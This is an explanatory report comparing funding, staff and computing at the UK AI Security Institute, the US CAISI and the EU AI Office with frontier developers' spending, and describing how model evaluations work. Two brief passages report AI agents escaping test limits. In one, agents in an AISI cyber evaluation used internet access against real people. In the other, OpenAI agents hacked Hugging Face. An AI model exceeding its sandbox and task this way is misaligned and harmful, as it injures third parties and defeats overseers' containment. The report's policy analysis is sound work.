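# Pay, budget and compute gaps between government AI institutes and frontier developers

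## What government AI institutes do and what the work requires

Government AI institutes are public bodies that test the most capable general-purpose AI models or supervise the companies that train them, known as frontier developers. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the European Union has the AI Office. All three have far less money and computing power than frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they pay their staff far less. These gaps matter because a government that cannot test a model has to rely on the developer's account of what the model can do.

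### The three bodies

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI says its purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It tests models before and after release, researches ways to make them safer, gives grants to outside researchers and briefs ministers. For most of its existence, it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office. Its spending for the earlier years is therefore recorded in DSIT's accounts.

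AISI cannot make anyone hand over a model. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it relies on developers' goodwill, and only new legislation would change this. In autumn 2026 it lost early access for 17 days through a decision in which neither it nor the British government had any part. Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on 22 September, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both firms to keep them from AISI until American agencies had finished their own tests. By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Even so, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published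 the day after the Telegraph story, AISI said it did not wish to mandate requirements for developers.

The American body also dates from November 2023, when the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute at NIST, the federal standards agency. Its early output included guidance for developers on reducing risk, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) lists a draft on preventing deliberate misuse of powerful models. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the president's preferred term for AI. CAISI is still the most convenient name for it.

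Its duties changed with its name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre now signs voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of national-security risks and assesses rival countries' models. It also represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a duty AISI does not have. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering tests before and after release. It has become less clear who directs the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would answer to the White House's science and cyber directors, although the centre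 remains a Commerce Department unit.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in early 2024 to help carry out the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The Office is part of the Commission's digital directorate, DG CONNECT. Under the Act, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must document them, and the makers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. Those duties began in August 2025, and the power to enforce them took effect in August 2026. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that the commissioner Henna Virkkunen had told the European Parliament before that date that companies would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, open their models to the Office. Companies that don't comply can be fined. The AI Office is thus a regulator as well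 as an institute, and the only one of the three that can compel companies to cooperate.

The three bodies share some of the work through a ten-member network founded in 2024. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it also dropped "safety" from its name. In July 2026 the network finished its first common guidance on how to test models.

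### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, including whether its safeguards hold. For example, an institute might test whether a model that a developer plans to release next month could help someone break into a company's network.

The institute first has to get access to the model. Before release, the model exists only on the developer's machines, so the two sides must agree on who may use it, for how long, in what form and under what confidentiality terms. A public version may refuse a request to attack something, which shows that the safeguards work on that request but not what the model could do without them. To find that out, testers need a version with the refusals switched off. Arranging access takes lawyers, security staff and senior people whom the developer trusts. A legal power like the AI Office's settles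 whether an institute gets access, but the institute still needs staff who know what to ask for. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, require no negotiation, but the institute must find the computers to run them.

The institute then chooses which risks to test, because a month is too short to test everything. AISI's research covers cyber attacks, safeguards, loss of human control, influence on people's views and several other areas, while CAISI concentrates on what it calls demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Choosing well takes people who know how real attackers work. Some of that knowledge is secret, so a government may know more than the developer in this part of the job, and CAISI's remit includes working with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

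Engineers then build the tasks. To test whether a model can break into a company network, they might build an imitation network, plant weaknesses in it and write a program that detects whether the model got in. The cheapest kind of test is an automated benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that software marks, often with the help of another language model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from January 2026, recommends such tests particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but says they cannot meet every aim. For example, they do not measure uplift, which is how much better a person does with the model's help than without it. Measuring uplift requires recruiting people, splitting them into groups and supervising them. CAISI was still consulting on how to do this well in November 2026, when it issued the draft announced in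 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

Tests also become less useful once they are public, because their answers can end up in the training data for later models, and a high score may then reflect memory. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* covered a separate NIST programme that keeps its test data hidden for this reason. So an institute needs people to write new tasks continually, and harder ones as models improve. Institutes save some of this effort by sharing software. AISI gives away its testing framework, Inspect, and other national institutes use it.

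Elicitation, the step outsiders most easily overlook, means getting the model's best performance. A model that fails with a plain instruction may succeed with better instructions, the right software tools, more time to work or several attempts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) treats elicitation experiments as part of designing the test. If an institute does elicitation badly, it may report that a dangerous model is harmless, and the mistake won't be visible in the results. Developers have an advantage because they built the model and have been working with it for months. An institute needs skilled engineers and a lot of computing to make up the difference.

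Testing a model on 200 tasks, with ten attempts at each and three ways of setting up the model, requires enough computing for 6,000 runs, and one run of a long task can last for hours. Using fewer tasks saves money but makes the result less precise. If a model solves 70% of 200 independent tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, and cutting it to 3 points takes 800 tasks. Real tasks are seldom independent or equally hard, so the work also requires statisticians. In guidance from February 2026, NIST applied a more elaborate statistical model to the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, and found that in many cases this model measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods do. Academics can also work at some scale. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response from Princeton scholars to the January draft, drew on more than 500 benchmark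 runs across 14 models.

Someone must also read the record of what the model did, because a bug in the test can make a capable model fail, and an agent (a model that acts on its own through software) can pass by looking up the answer.

Running the tests can itself be dangerous. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people, well outside their task. AISI stopped its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes that followed: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of the tests and a review of how AISI designs them. Several AISI teams worked on the changes, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and most testing resumed only around the end of September. This was a large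 diversion for an institute with a little over 100 technical staff.

The last step is to report the results. The developer wants to know what to fix before release, and ministers want to know whether to worry. AISI's directors gave the prime minister their view in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported AISI's message that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems. Writing for the public is harder because a full account of how a model broke into a network would also serve as instructions, so someone with technical knowledge and a security clearance has to decide what to leave out.

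### Why a government might want its own testers

Developers run evaluations like this one themselves, with more staff, more computing power and full access to the model. At first glance, a second team with fewer resources seems to add little.

But the developer also profits from the release. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI, where the US government has largely trusted the industry to police itself, with cars, which a federal agency crash-tests before publishing the data. A government without testers knows only what a model's maker chooses to measure and disclose, and it cannot check whether the maker is being honest.

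In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked Britain's minister for AI how confident the government was that developers' tests before release were robust enough, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. A minister probably could not answer the first question without staff who have run such tests. Government testers can also run the same test on several companies' models before release, which a single developer can rarely do because it lacks access to the other companies' models.

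One reasonable objection is that private firms and non-profits could do the testing instead, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build up that industry. But in their scheme AISI would help set the requirements for private testers, so the government would still need experts. A more awkward objection is that an institute independent of companies may not be independent of politicians. According to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, some critics worry that CAISI's new closeness to the White House could lead officials to alter or mute its findings, though others argue that it might bring the centre more prominence and money. AISI's accident in August also showed that public testers can lose control of agents too.

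### How to compare the figures

Financial figures in this field take several forms and are easy to compare wrongly. A developer may announce a commitment that runs for many years, while an institute's budget usually covers one. Financial years also start at different times, in April for Britain, October for the United States and January for the EU.

It matters as much whether the money has been requested, authorised, appropriated or spent. In the United States, the president requests a sum and Congress may authorise it, which only permits a later grant. An agency can spend only what Congress appropriates, meaning grants. The amount actually spent can differ from all three figures.

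Exchange rates also distort budget comparisons, though less. The same Associated Press story on ABC News put CAISI's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. AISI gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, which is 8.3 times CAISI's at $1.25 to the pound and 8.9 times at $1.35. A ratio quoted to a decimal place therefore needs the exchange rate and its date.

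A worse error is to credit an institute with its parent's resources. AISI advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, but that is the value of a national programme that many others also use. NIST's budget likewise pays for far more than CAISI.

Headcounts are also hard to compare, because the three bodies do different jobs. The AI Office had more than 140 staff when Virkkunen answered parliament, compared with about 100 technical staff at AISI, but only a little over 40 of the 140 worked in its AI safety unit. Much of the Office's other work has no equivalent at AISI, which enforces no law. CAISI spends part of its small budget on standards and on foreign models. Developers are even harder to compare with institutes, because they use most of their computing to build and sell models, which institutes do not have to do. A developer with a thousand times an institute's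 total budget does not have a thousand times its testing budget. Comparing testing budgets would be fairest, but they are seldom public.

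## What budget documents show about the institutes' funding

Britain and the United States each publish a budget figure for their institute. AISI has had between £60 million and £70 million a year since 2025, while CAISI has had about $10 million. The European Union publishes no figure for the AI Office, so readers have to estimate it from the number of staff. The British and American governments both proposed large increases in 2026, but it is still unclear how much money either institute will get in any one year.

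### Britain

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, to which the government gave £100 million in 2023. That was a single sum to start the work, so comparing it with AISI's later annual budgets would not show that funding fell. It is hard to trace how quickly the money was spent. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, a memorandum explaining changes to the department's budget during the year, records no research spending by AISI for 2024/25, on the grounds that AISI "was established at the start of 2025-26". AISI was already 17 months old by then, so presumably it first got its own budget line in April 2025 and its earlier costs were recorded under the department's other lines.

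The annual figures start with 2025/26, when DSIT allocated AISI £66 million from a research and development budget of £13.9 billion. In the June 2025 Spending Review, the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years ahead. AISI's share was £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

The £240 million was a small cut to AISI's annual budget. In October 2025, DSIT (2025) broke it down into £60 million for each of the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30, compared with the £66 million a year AISI already had. According to a footnote, the money would "maintain current operations". Assuming prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, a real-terms fall of 16% from the £66 million. DSIT's research budget as a whole was due to grow in real terms over the same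 period. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, was due to rise from £184 million to £400 million.

By the time of the Supplementary Estimate, AISI's planned spending for 2025/26 had risen to £69.0 million. DSIT included that figure as background and warned that it was not a firm spending commitment, so it is neither an audited result nor an amount Parliament voted for AISI. Readers may therefore see AISI's budget given as £60 million, £66 million or £69 million, and each figure is correct for some year and some stage of the budget process.

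In Britain, AISI's funding counts as research and development, which DSIT's accounts record as capital spending. AISI's capital spending should not be compared with a developer's, because it also covers research work, while a developer's goes mostly to data centres and chips.

The flat funding plan lasted about a year. On 24 October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the money is for research, testing new AI systems and developing technical standards to reduce the risks. Twelve days earlier, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the AI minister, Narayan, had promised AISI a significant role in shaping standards. Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026* that the Chancellor, John Healey, included the £120 million in his Budget on 28 October.

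The Treasury's announcement gives the total for AISI but not the number of years it covers, although it gives an annual figure of £10 million for work on AI and jobs. AISI's annual budget can therefore only be estimated. If AISI spent all the new money in one year, on top of the planned £60 million, it would have £180 million for that year. If it spread the money evenly, it would have £100 million a year over the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, or £90 million a year over four years starting with 2026/27.

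Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) gives one clue to the timetable, because it listed an extra £23 million for research on the economic impact of AI. If this is the work that the Treasury costs at £10 million a year, the item covers a little over two years. AISI's money may not follow the same timetable, but if it did, AISI would have roughly £110 million a year. Even on the four-year assumption, the increase is half as much again as the planned budget, so AISI's funding is clearly growing. AISI remains small beside the companies it tests. The £120 million is about $160 million, whereas Reuters put Anthropic's operating expenses for the previous year alone at more than $12 billion.

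AISI's share was about a sixth of the AI package in the Budget, which Koopman put at more than £700 million. The package also includes £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. None of this money goes to AISI, and the new bodies may make hiring harder for AISI because they will need some of the same specialists.

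### The United States

Under the explanatory statement that accompanied the spending bill for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), NIST was to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement, of which "up to $10,000,000" was for CAISI. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the passage.

NIST had to spend at least $55 million on AI, while CAISI's share was capped at $10 million and had no minimum. NIST could have given CAISI $6 million and still followed the instruction, so the $10 million sometimes quoted as CAISI's budget is a maximum. In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, including universities and software firms, described the $10 million as allocated to CAISI in a letter to the House appropriations committee. They asked Congress to increase funding for both CAISI and NIST but did not name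 a sum.

CAISI seems to have received about that much in practice. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June briefing by NIST's budget and policy directors, gave $11.0 million as the baseline for the centre's growth. It did not explain the extra million, which may have come from NIST's general laboratory budget.

According to the same briefing, the administration asked to raise CAISI's funding to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, two and a half times its current level. CAISI would use the money to lead American testing of commercial AI systems, including for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and to analyse Chinese models. But the first aim listed was to speed up AI innovation and the adoption of American AI abroad, so the increase can't all be counted as money for testing.

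The administration's request includes this increase but would cut NIST's overall funding by 28%, from $1,183.9 million in fiscal 2026 to $854.0 million. The 2026 figure excludes $663.2 million of NIST's $1,847.1 million appropriation, which was for projects picked by members of Congress, many of them outside NIST. Just over half of the cut would come from ending a programme that helps small manufacturers and has little to do with testing AI.

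The laboratory budget, which pays for NIST's research, would fall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Since CAISI would gain $17.0 million, the rest of that budget would lose about $132 million. NIST said it would protect AI, cybersecurity, its measurement services and several other fields, so the cuts would fall mostly on other work. They might still affect CAISI if it relies on colleagues elsewhere in NIST for statistics or computing support.

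House appropriators rejected much of the overall cut. Their version gave NIST $1,025.2 million, excluding earmarks, and kept the manufacturing programme. But it gave the laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration had requested. These totals do not show how much CAISI would get.

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2032. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called that figure "insufficient" and offered but then withdrew an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He said that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed to do its job. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but did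 not want the argument over money to endanger the bill. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

Oddly, the bill would authorise $8 million a year less than the administration had requested for 2027. Obernolte's uncertainty was reasonable, though, because CAISI's workload depends on how many models developers release, how many developers agree to tests and how much computing each test takes, none of which is easy to predict six years ahead. Even the $100 million would only have been authorised, not provided.

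At the end of June, the $28.0 million was a request, and the $20 million was in a bill that had passed one committee. The House and Senate had not yet agreed on the spending bills for fiscal 2027. The "up to $10 million" for fiscal 2026 is the most recent funding Congress is known to have approved for CAISI.

### Does CAISI get an eighth of AISI's budget?

Budget figures for fiscal 2026 support the Associated Press's ratio. That year overlaps with the second half of Britain's 2025/26 and the first half of its 2026/27, so the fairest British figure is £63 million, the average of £66 million and £60 million. This is $84 million at the exchange rate Reuters used in October 2026, about 75 pence to the dollar. AISI therefore had 8.4 times the $10 million that Congress allowed CAISI, or 7.7 times the $11.0 million that NIST reported.

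The ratio of AISI's budget to CAISI's may change. If AISI gets £90–100 million a year and CAISI stays at $10 million, AISI will have 12 or 13 times as much. If Congress gives CAISI the $28.0 million, AISI will have between 4 and 5 times as much.

### The European Union

Because the AI Office is part of a larger department, its salaries, projects and contracts are spread across several budgets. Its headcount, over 140 in 2026, is the best evidence of its size. Pisonero Hernández reported that most of the 40 or more people in its AI safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

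The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 posts as contract agents (staff on fixed-term contracts) over the course of 2027. If the Commission fills all of them and nobody leaves, the Office will have about 180 people. The posts are for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, but the call does not give the number of each. Most recruits will join either the safety unit or the unit that handles regulation and compliance. The technology specialists would build and run tests on general-purpose models and help investigate possible breaches of the AI Act.

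If one employee costs the Commission between €100,000 and €200,000 a year, including pension, office and equipment, then 140 people cost roughly €14–28 million a year, of which the 40 in the safety unit account for €4–8 million. The 40 new posts would add perhaps €4 million, since contract agents tend to be cheaper than permanent officials. These figures depend entirely on the assumed cost per person and could easily be off by a third.

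They also leave out what the Office buys. It can pay outside firms, through public tenders, to develop or run tests, and it can draw on Digital Europe, the EU's funding programme for digital technology. A comparison with AISI should include the testing contracts but not the whole of Digital Europe, because much of that programme's money helps businesses and public bodies use technology. Counting all of it would greatly overstate the money the Office has for testing.

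For the same reason, the staff estimate should not be compared directly with AISI's budget. AISI's £66 million works out at up to £660,000 for each of the "over a hundred" technical experts Narayan mentioned. That is far more than any civil servant earns, because the money also pays for other staff, grants to outside researchers and running tests. A like-for-like comparison would need AISI's wage bill or the AI Office's full costs.

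| Body | Most recent settled money | Money or posts in prospect | Headcount in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million for 2025/26 (allocated; later revised to £69.0 million); £60 million for 2026/27 (planned) | £120 million extra (announced October 2026, no period given) | Over 100 technical experts |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 (appropriated) | $28.0 million for fiscal 2027 (requested); $20 million a year for fiscal 2027–2032 (authorisation bill, through committee in June 2026) | No figure in NIST's budget briefings |
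| AI Office | No single budget line; €14–28 million for staff in 2026 (estimate) | About 40 contract posts in 2027 (subject to EU budgets) | Over 140, of whom over 40 in the safety unit |

### What the budget calendar does to planning

An institute has to know its budget for the next two years to hire a senior engineer or rent computing power for that long, but CAISI often does not know its budget for the current year. Congress is supposed to pass spending bills before the fiscal year starts on 1 October. If it misses that date, it can pass a continuing resolution, which funds agencies at about the previous year's level and normally bars them from starting anything new. If it passes neither, much of the government shuts down.

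A continuing resolution funded NIST for all of fiscal 2025, and its laboratories received $857.2 million, the same as in fiscal 2024. Fiscal 2026 began with a record-long shutdown, and the Senate did not pass the bill funding NIST until 15 January 2026. Agencies then had 45 days from enactment to send Congress a spending plan. The March edition of Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) still showed NIST's plan under review in the executive branch, nearly halfway through the fiscal year.

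If fiscal 2027 followed the same course, CAISI would learn in January whether it had $28.0 million, and NIST would finish its spending plan in March at the earliest. That would leave about seven months to recruit people and sign contracts with a budget two and a half times the old one. NIST could not easily start early by moving money from elsewhere, because the fiscal 2026 terms barred agencies from reallocating funds without going through the appropriations committees.

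Britain's system offers more certainty. DSIT's October 2025 plans were its first multi-year research budget since 2022, and the Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) welcomed the greater security and ability to plan. AISI could expect close to £60 million four years ahead. But DSIT asked readers to treat the figures as a guide, and reserved the right to move money between years, take it from programmes that underspend and drop work that was not delivering. The next spending review could also change the later years.

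A long plan can become outdated, too. The government fixed AISI's flat £60 million in 2025 and had found it inadequate by October 2026. It got around this by adding money outside the normal budget cycle, which works as long as ministers stay interested. Annual budgets at least force politicians to reconsider funding every year, and the proposed increase for CAISI is proportionally larger than any in AISI's four-year plan.

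The EU plans its spending the furthest ahead of the three. It agrees a framework that limits spending for seven years and then passes annual budgets within it. The present framework ends in 2027, and the next covers 2028 to 2034. The timing is awkward for the AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 and wants to expand in the last year of the old framework. According to the call for contract agents, the posts depended on both the 2027 budget and the next framework, and the Commission might adjust, postpone or stop the recruitment.

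The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six. Someone who starts in July 2027 will need an extension in July 2028, under a budget framework that the EU had not agreed when applications closed in September 2026. Once the framework is in place, the Office should have more certainty about its funding than CAISI has ever had, but the sums settled at the start will have to allow for the cost of testing models in 2034.

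### Resources that do not appear in the budgets

Staff on loan are the largest omission from the budget totals. When an agency lends a specialist but keeps paying the salary, the cost stays in the lender's accounts. A weapons scientist from one of CAISI's partner agencies could contribute a great deal to a test without adding to CAISI's budget. The AI Office gets support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had offered access to its Mythos model, and AISI gets support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. None of the three institutes' totals includes this help, so all three are probably stronger than their budgets suggest. CAISI may gain the most from it, because it has the smallest budget and the most agencies to call on.

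Budget documents also leave out free computing time and developers' model credits, because no money changes hands. Institutes can also lend staff to other offices. If CAISI's senior officials answer to the White House while the Commerce Department pays them, some of CAISI's budget may be paying for work unrelated to testing.

AISI's move to the Cabinet Office will make the British figures harder to follow as well. When government cyber teams moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in June 2025, DSIT restated the previous year's figures to allow comparison. Unless the Cabinet Office does the same for AISI, it will be hard to tell how much of any change in its budget is new money.

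A budget also does not show whether an institute spent the money. If AISI cannot recruit enough engineers, part of its £120 million may go unspent or move to another programme, and this would appear only in accounts published after the year ends.

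## What company accounts show about developers' spending

AISI's £66 million for 2025/26, about $88 million, is roughly 1/2,300 of what Alphabet, the owner of Google DeepMind, planned to invest in 2026, but about two-fifths of the estimated cost of training one large model. The size of the gap therefore depends more on which company figure is used than on how precise AISI's figure is.

### Five amounts that are easy to confuse

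Capital spending buys assets that last for years, mainly data centres and the chips inside them. *The finances of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion and the operating cost at $0.9 billion a year. Alphabet and Meta build their own data centres, so their computing costs appear first as capital spending. Anthropic rents computing from suppliers including Google, so its computing costs appear as running costs. Adding Alphabet's capital spending to Anthropic's computing bill would therefore count some of the same chips twice.

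Research computing is a developer's yearly spending on chip time for developing models, including failed experiments and models it never releases. The cost of a final training run is a small part of this, because it covers only the run that produces the released model. Staff costs include salaries and equity (shares or rights to shares). Spending on safety testing overlaps with the other categories, since an evaluation uses both staff and computing. A company would have to decide what counted as testing before it could publish a total.

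The figures also differ in reliability. Alphabet and Meta publish audited accounts every year and unaudited ones every quarter. Anthropic has published accounts because it wants to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's 2025 figures come from leaked accounts, and nearly everything known about the cost of individual training runs comes from outside estimates.

### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual warning that its contents are "not complete and may be changed", and half-year accounts in such filings are normally unaudited. The filing is still much better evidence than the earlier leaks and projections.

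Anthropic reported an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, which implies operating costs of about $17.0 billion. Its net loss of $80.7 billion is quoted most often but has little to do with spending. Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that $72.4 billion of the net loss was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that convert into shares, not money Anthropic paid to anyone.

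Just over half of those costs went on computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the amount as $8.945 billion. The remaining costs, about $8.0 billion, included pay, sales and marketing. In the first half of 2025, computing cost $2.3 billion.

The $8.9 billion covers both research and the computing used to answer customers' requests. The latest available split between the two is for 2025 and rests on weaker evidence. Epoch AI, drawing on reporting by The Information, estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on running models that year, out of a total of $9.7 billion. The total is based on December 2025 projections that Anthropic called optimistic, and Reuters later put the year's operating expenses at more than $12 billion. If training had kept its 60% share of computing, it would have cost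 about $5.4 billion in the first half of 2026. The true figure may well be lower, because revenue grew more than thirteenfold and serving customers takes a lot of chips.

Anthropic reported an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion for the half-year, which excludes the cost of share-based pay and non-cash charitable donations. The difference between that profit and its operating loss is $2.3 billion, so share-based pay was at most $2.3 billion.

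Much of the gap with governments comes from how fast developers' spending has grown. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. The £100 million that Britain gave its Frontier AI Taskforce was more than a quarter of Anthropic's 2023 spending, while AISI's £66 million is about 0.2% of the company's current annual rate. British funding stayed almost flat as Anthropic's annual rate of spending grew about ninetyfold.

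Anthropic's future commitments are larger still, but they cover many years. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reported $637 billion of computing commitments. They included payments to SpaceX that would rise to $3.1 billion a month, although either side could cancel that deal with 90 days' notice. Anthropic amended the filing a week later. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, reported that the company now expected to spend more than $895 billion, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. That $448 billion averages a little over $100 billion a year.

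Rubio-Licht also attributed a third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion largely to computing costs. But computing cost nearly $10 billion and revenue was $17 billion, so most of the loss probably came from further accounting charges like those in the first half.

### OpenAI's leaked accounts

*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) uses audited documents, also verified by the Financial Times, that show OpenAI lost about $38.5 billion in 2025. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports revenue of $13 billion. Spending therefore exceeded revenue by $21 billion, and the other $17 billion or so of the loss must have come from items outside ordinary spending. The right figure to compare with an institute's budget is therefore the $34 billion in spending, rather than the $38.5 billion loss.

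Figures for 2026 are less reliable. Epoch AI (2026) reported that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on computing during the year. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) relied on people familiar with the company's finances. Cash burn is the cash a company pays out minus the cash it takes in, so it falls when sales rise even if spending stays the same. It is a poor measure of how much a company spends on research, and adding it to the $50 billion would be a mistake.

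### Alphabet and Meta

Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) reported that Alphabet planned up to $205 billion of capital spending for 2026 and Meta up to $145 billion. Alphabet is on course to meet its plan. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reported $51.4 billion of capital spending in the third quarter and calculated that the company would need another $63–73 billion in the fourth to do so. Alphabet's third-quarter capital spending was 121% of the cash its business generated, and it also raised $41.1 billion that quarter by selling shares and notes, which no government institute can do.

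These totals do not show how much companies spend on frontier AI. Epoch AI's high estimate of Google DeepMind's computing at the end of 2025 is two and a half times its low estimate, because Epoch AI did not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other uses. It had the same problem with Meta. In a separate analysis of the whole industry, Epoch AI concluded that most AI computing probably does not go to frontier AI.

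### Twenty-six minutes of Alphabet's spending

Alphabet's planned spending of $205 billion a year is about $23.4 million an hour. At that rate it would spend as much as CAISI's $10 million in about 26 minutes and AISI's $88 million in just under four hours. Alphabet already spent at about this rate in the third quarter, when its actual spending of $51.4 billion came to about $23 million an hour. At Meta's planned rate, the times would be 36 minutes and a little over five hours.

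This comparison badly exaggerates how far governments lag in testing. Much of what Alphabet builds serves cloud customers, including Anthropic, and ordinary products such as search. The assets also last for years, whereas an institute uses up its budget in one year. If the assets last six years on average and a quarter of them serve Google DeepMind, the relevant cost of one year's purchases is about $8.5 billion a year, or just under $1 million an hour. At that rate, CAISI's budget would last about ten hours and AISI's nearly four days. Both assumptions are only illustrations, but they make the gap 24 times smaller with the same reported figures.

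Even the smaller ratio includes the cost of training models, but an institute can test a frontier model without training one, and a single evaluation costs far less. If each of the 6,000 runs in the earlier example cost $50 in computing, the evaluation would cost $300,000, or 3% of CAISI's annual maximum. Some runs cost much more than $50, and staff would add a good deal, but the total would still be far below the cost of training a frontier model.

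There is still a case for looking at total spending. Institutes compete with the whole company to hire engineers, and the company can afford to pay them according to what they add to a product with billions in revenue. Higher spending also tends to mean more models to test, more often. The hourly ratio is therefore a fair indication of bargaining power, but a poor indication of the cost of the work.

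### What one training run costs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, set out the standard calculation for Epoch AI. It starts with the number of arithmetic operations in the run, measured in FLOP, and works out how many hours of chip time they would take:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

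Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

Nvidia's H800 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation, it completes about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 112 million chip-hours. With 50,000 chips, the run would take about three months. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $225 million.

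The estimate is sensitive to the assumptions. Denain and Wu allow utilisation of 15–35% for the main stage of training and prices of $1.50–3.00 an hour, so the same run could cost between about $120 million and $560 million. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model is trained on scored attempts at tasks, uses chips less efficiently. Their main text assumes 5–20% utilisation for this stage, but their appendix assumes 1–10%. The discrepancy could change the estimate a lot for a model that had a long period of such training. At 5% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost more than $1.1 billion.

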